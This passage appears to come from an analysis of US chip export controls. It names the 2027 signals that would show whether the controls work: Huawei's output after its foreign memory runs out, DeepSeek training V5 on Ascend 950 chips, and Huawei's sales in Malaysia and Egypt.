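Two developments in 2027 should help to settle the dispute. Huawei will have used up its foreign memory, and if its output then falls or its prices keep rising, the controls are working as their supporters expect. If its output grows rapidly with Chinese memory alone, that would support Huang's view. Singh says DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. If V5 trails American models by no more than V4 Pro did, it would be the best evidence yet that Chinese companies can replace Nvidia for training. If DeepSeek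 has to return to Nvidia again, or V5 is much further behind, the evidence will favour supporters of the controls.

Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and most Malaysian buyers now need an American licence for Nvidia's best chips. If they turn to Huawei while they wait for a licence, the controls will have caused Nvidia to lose customers outside China as well.
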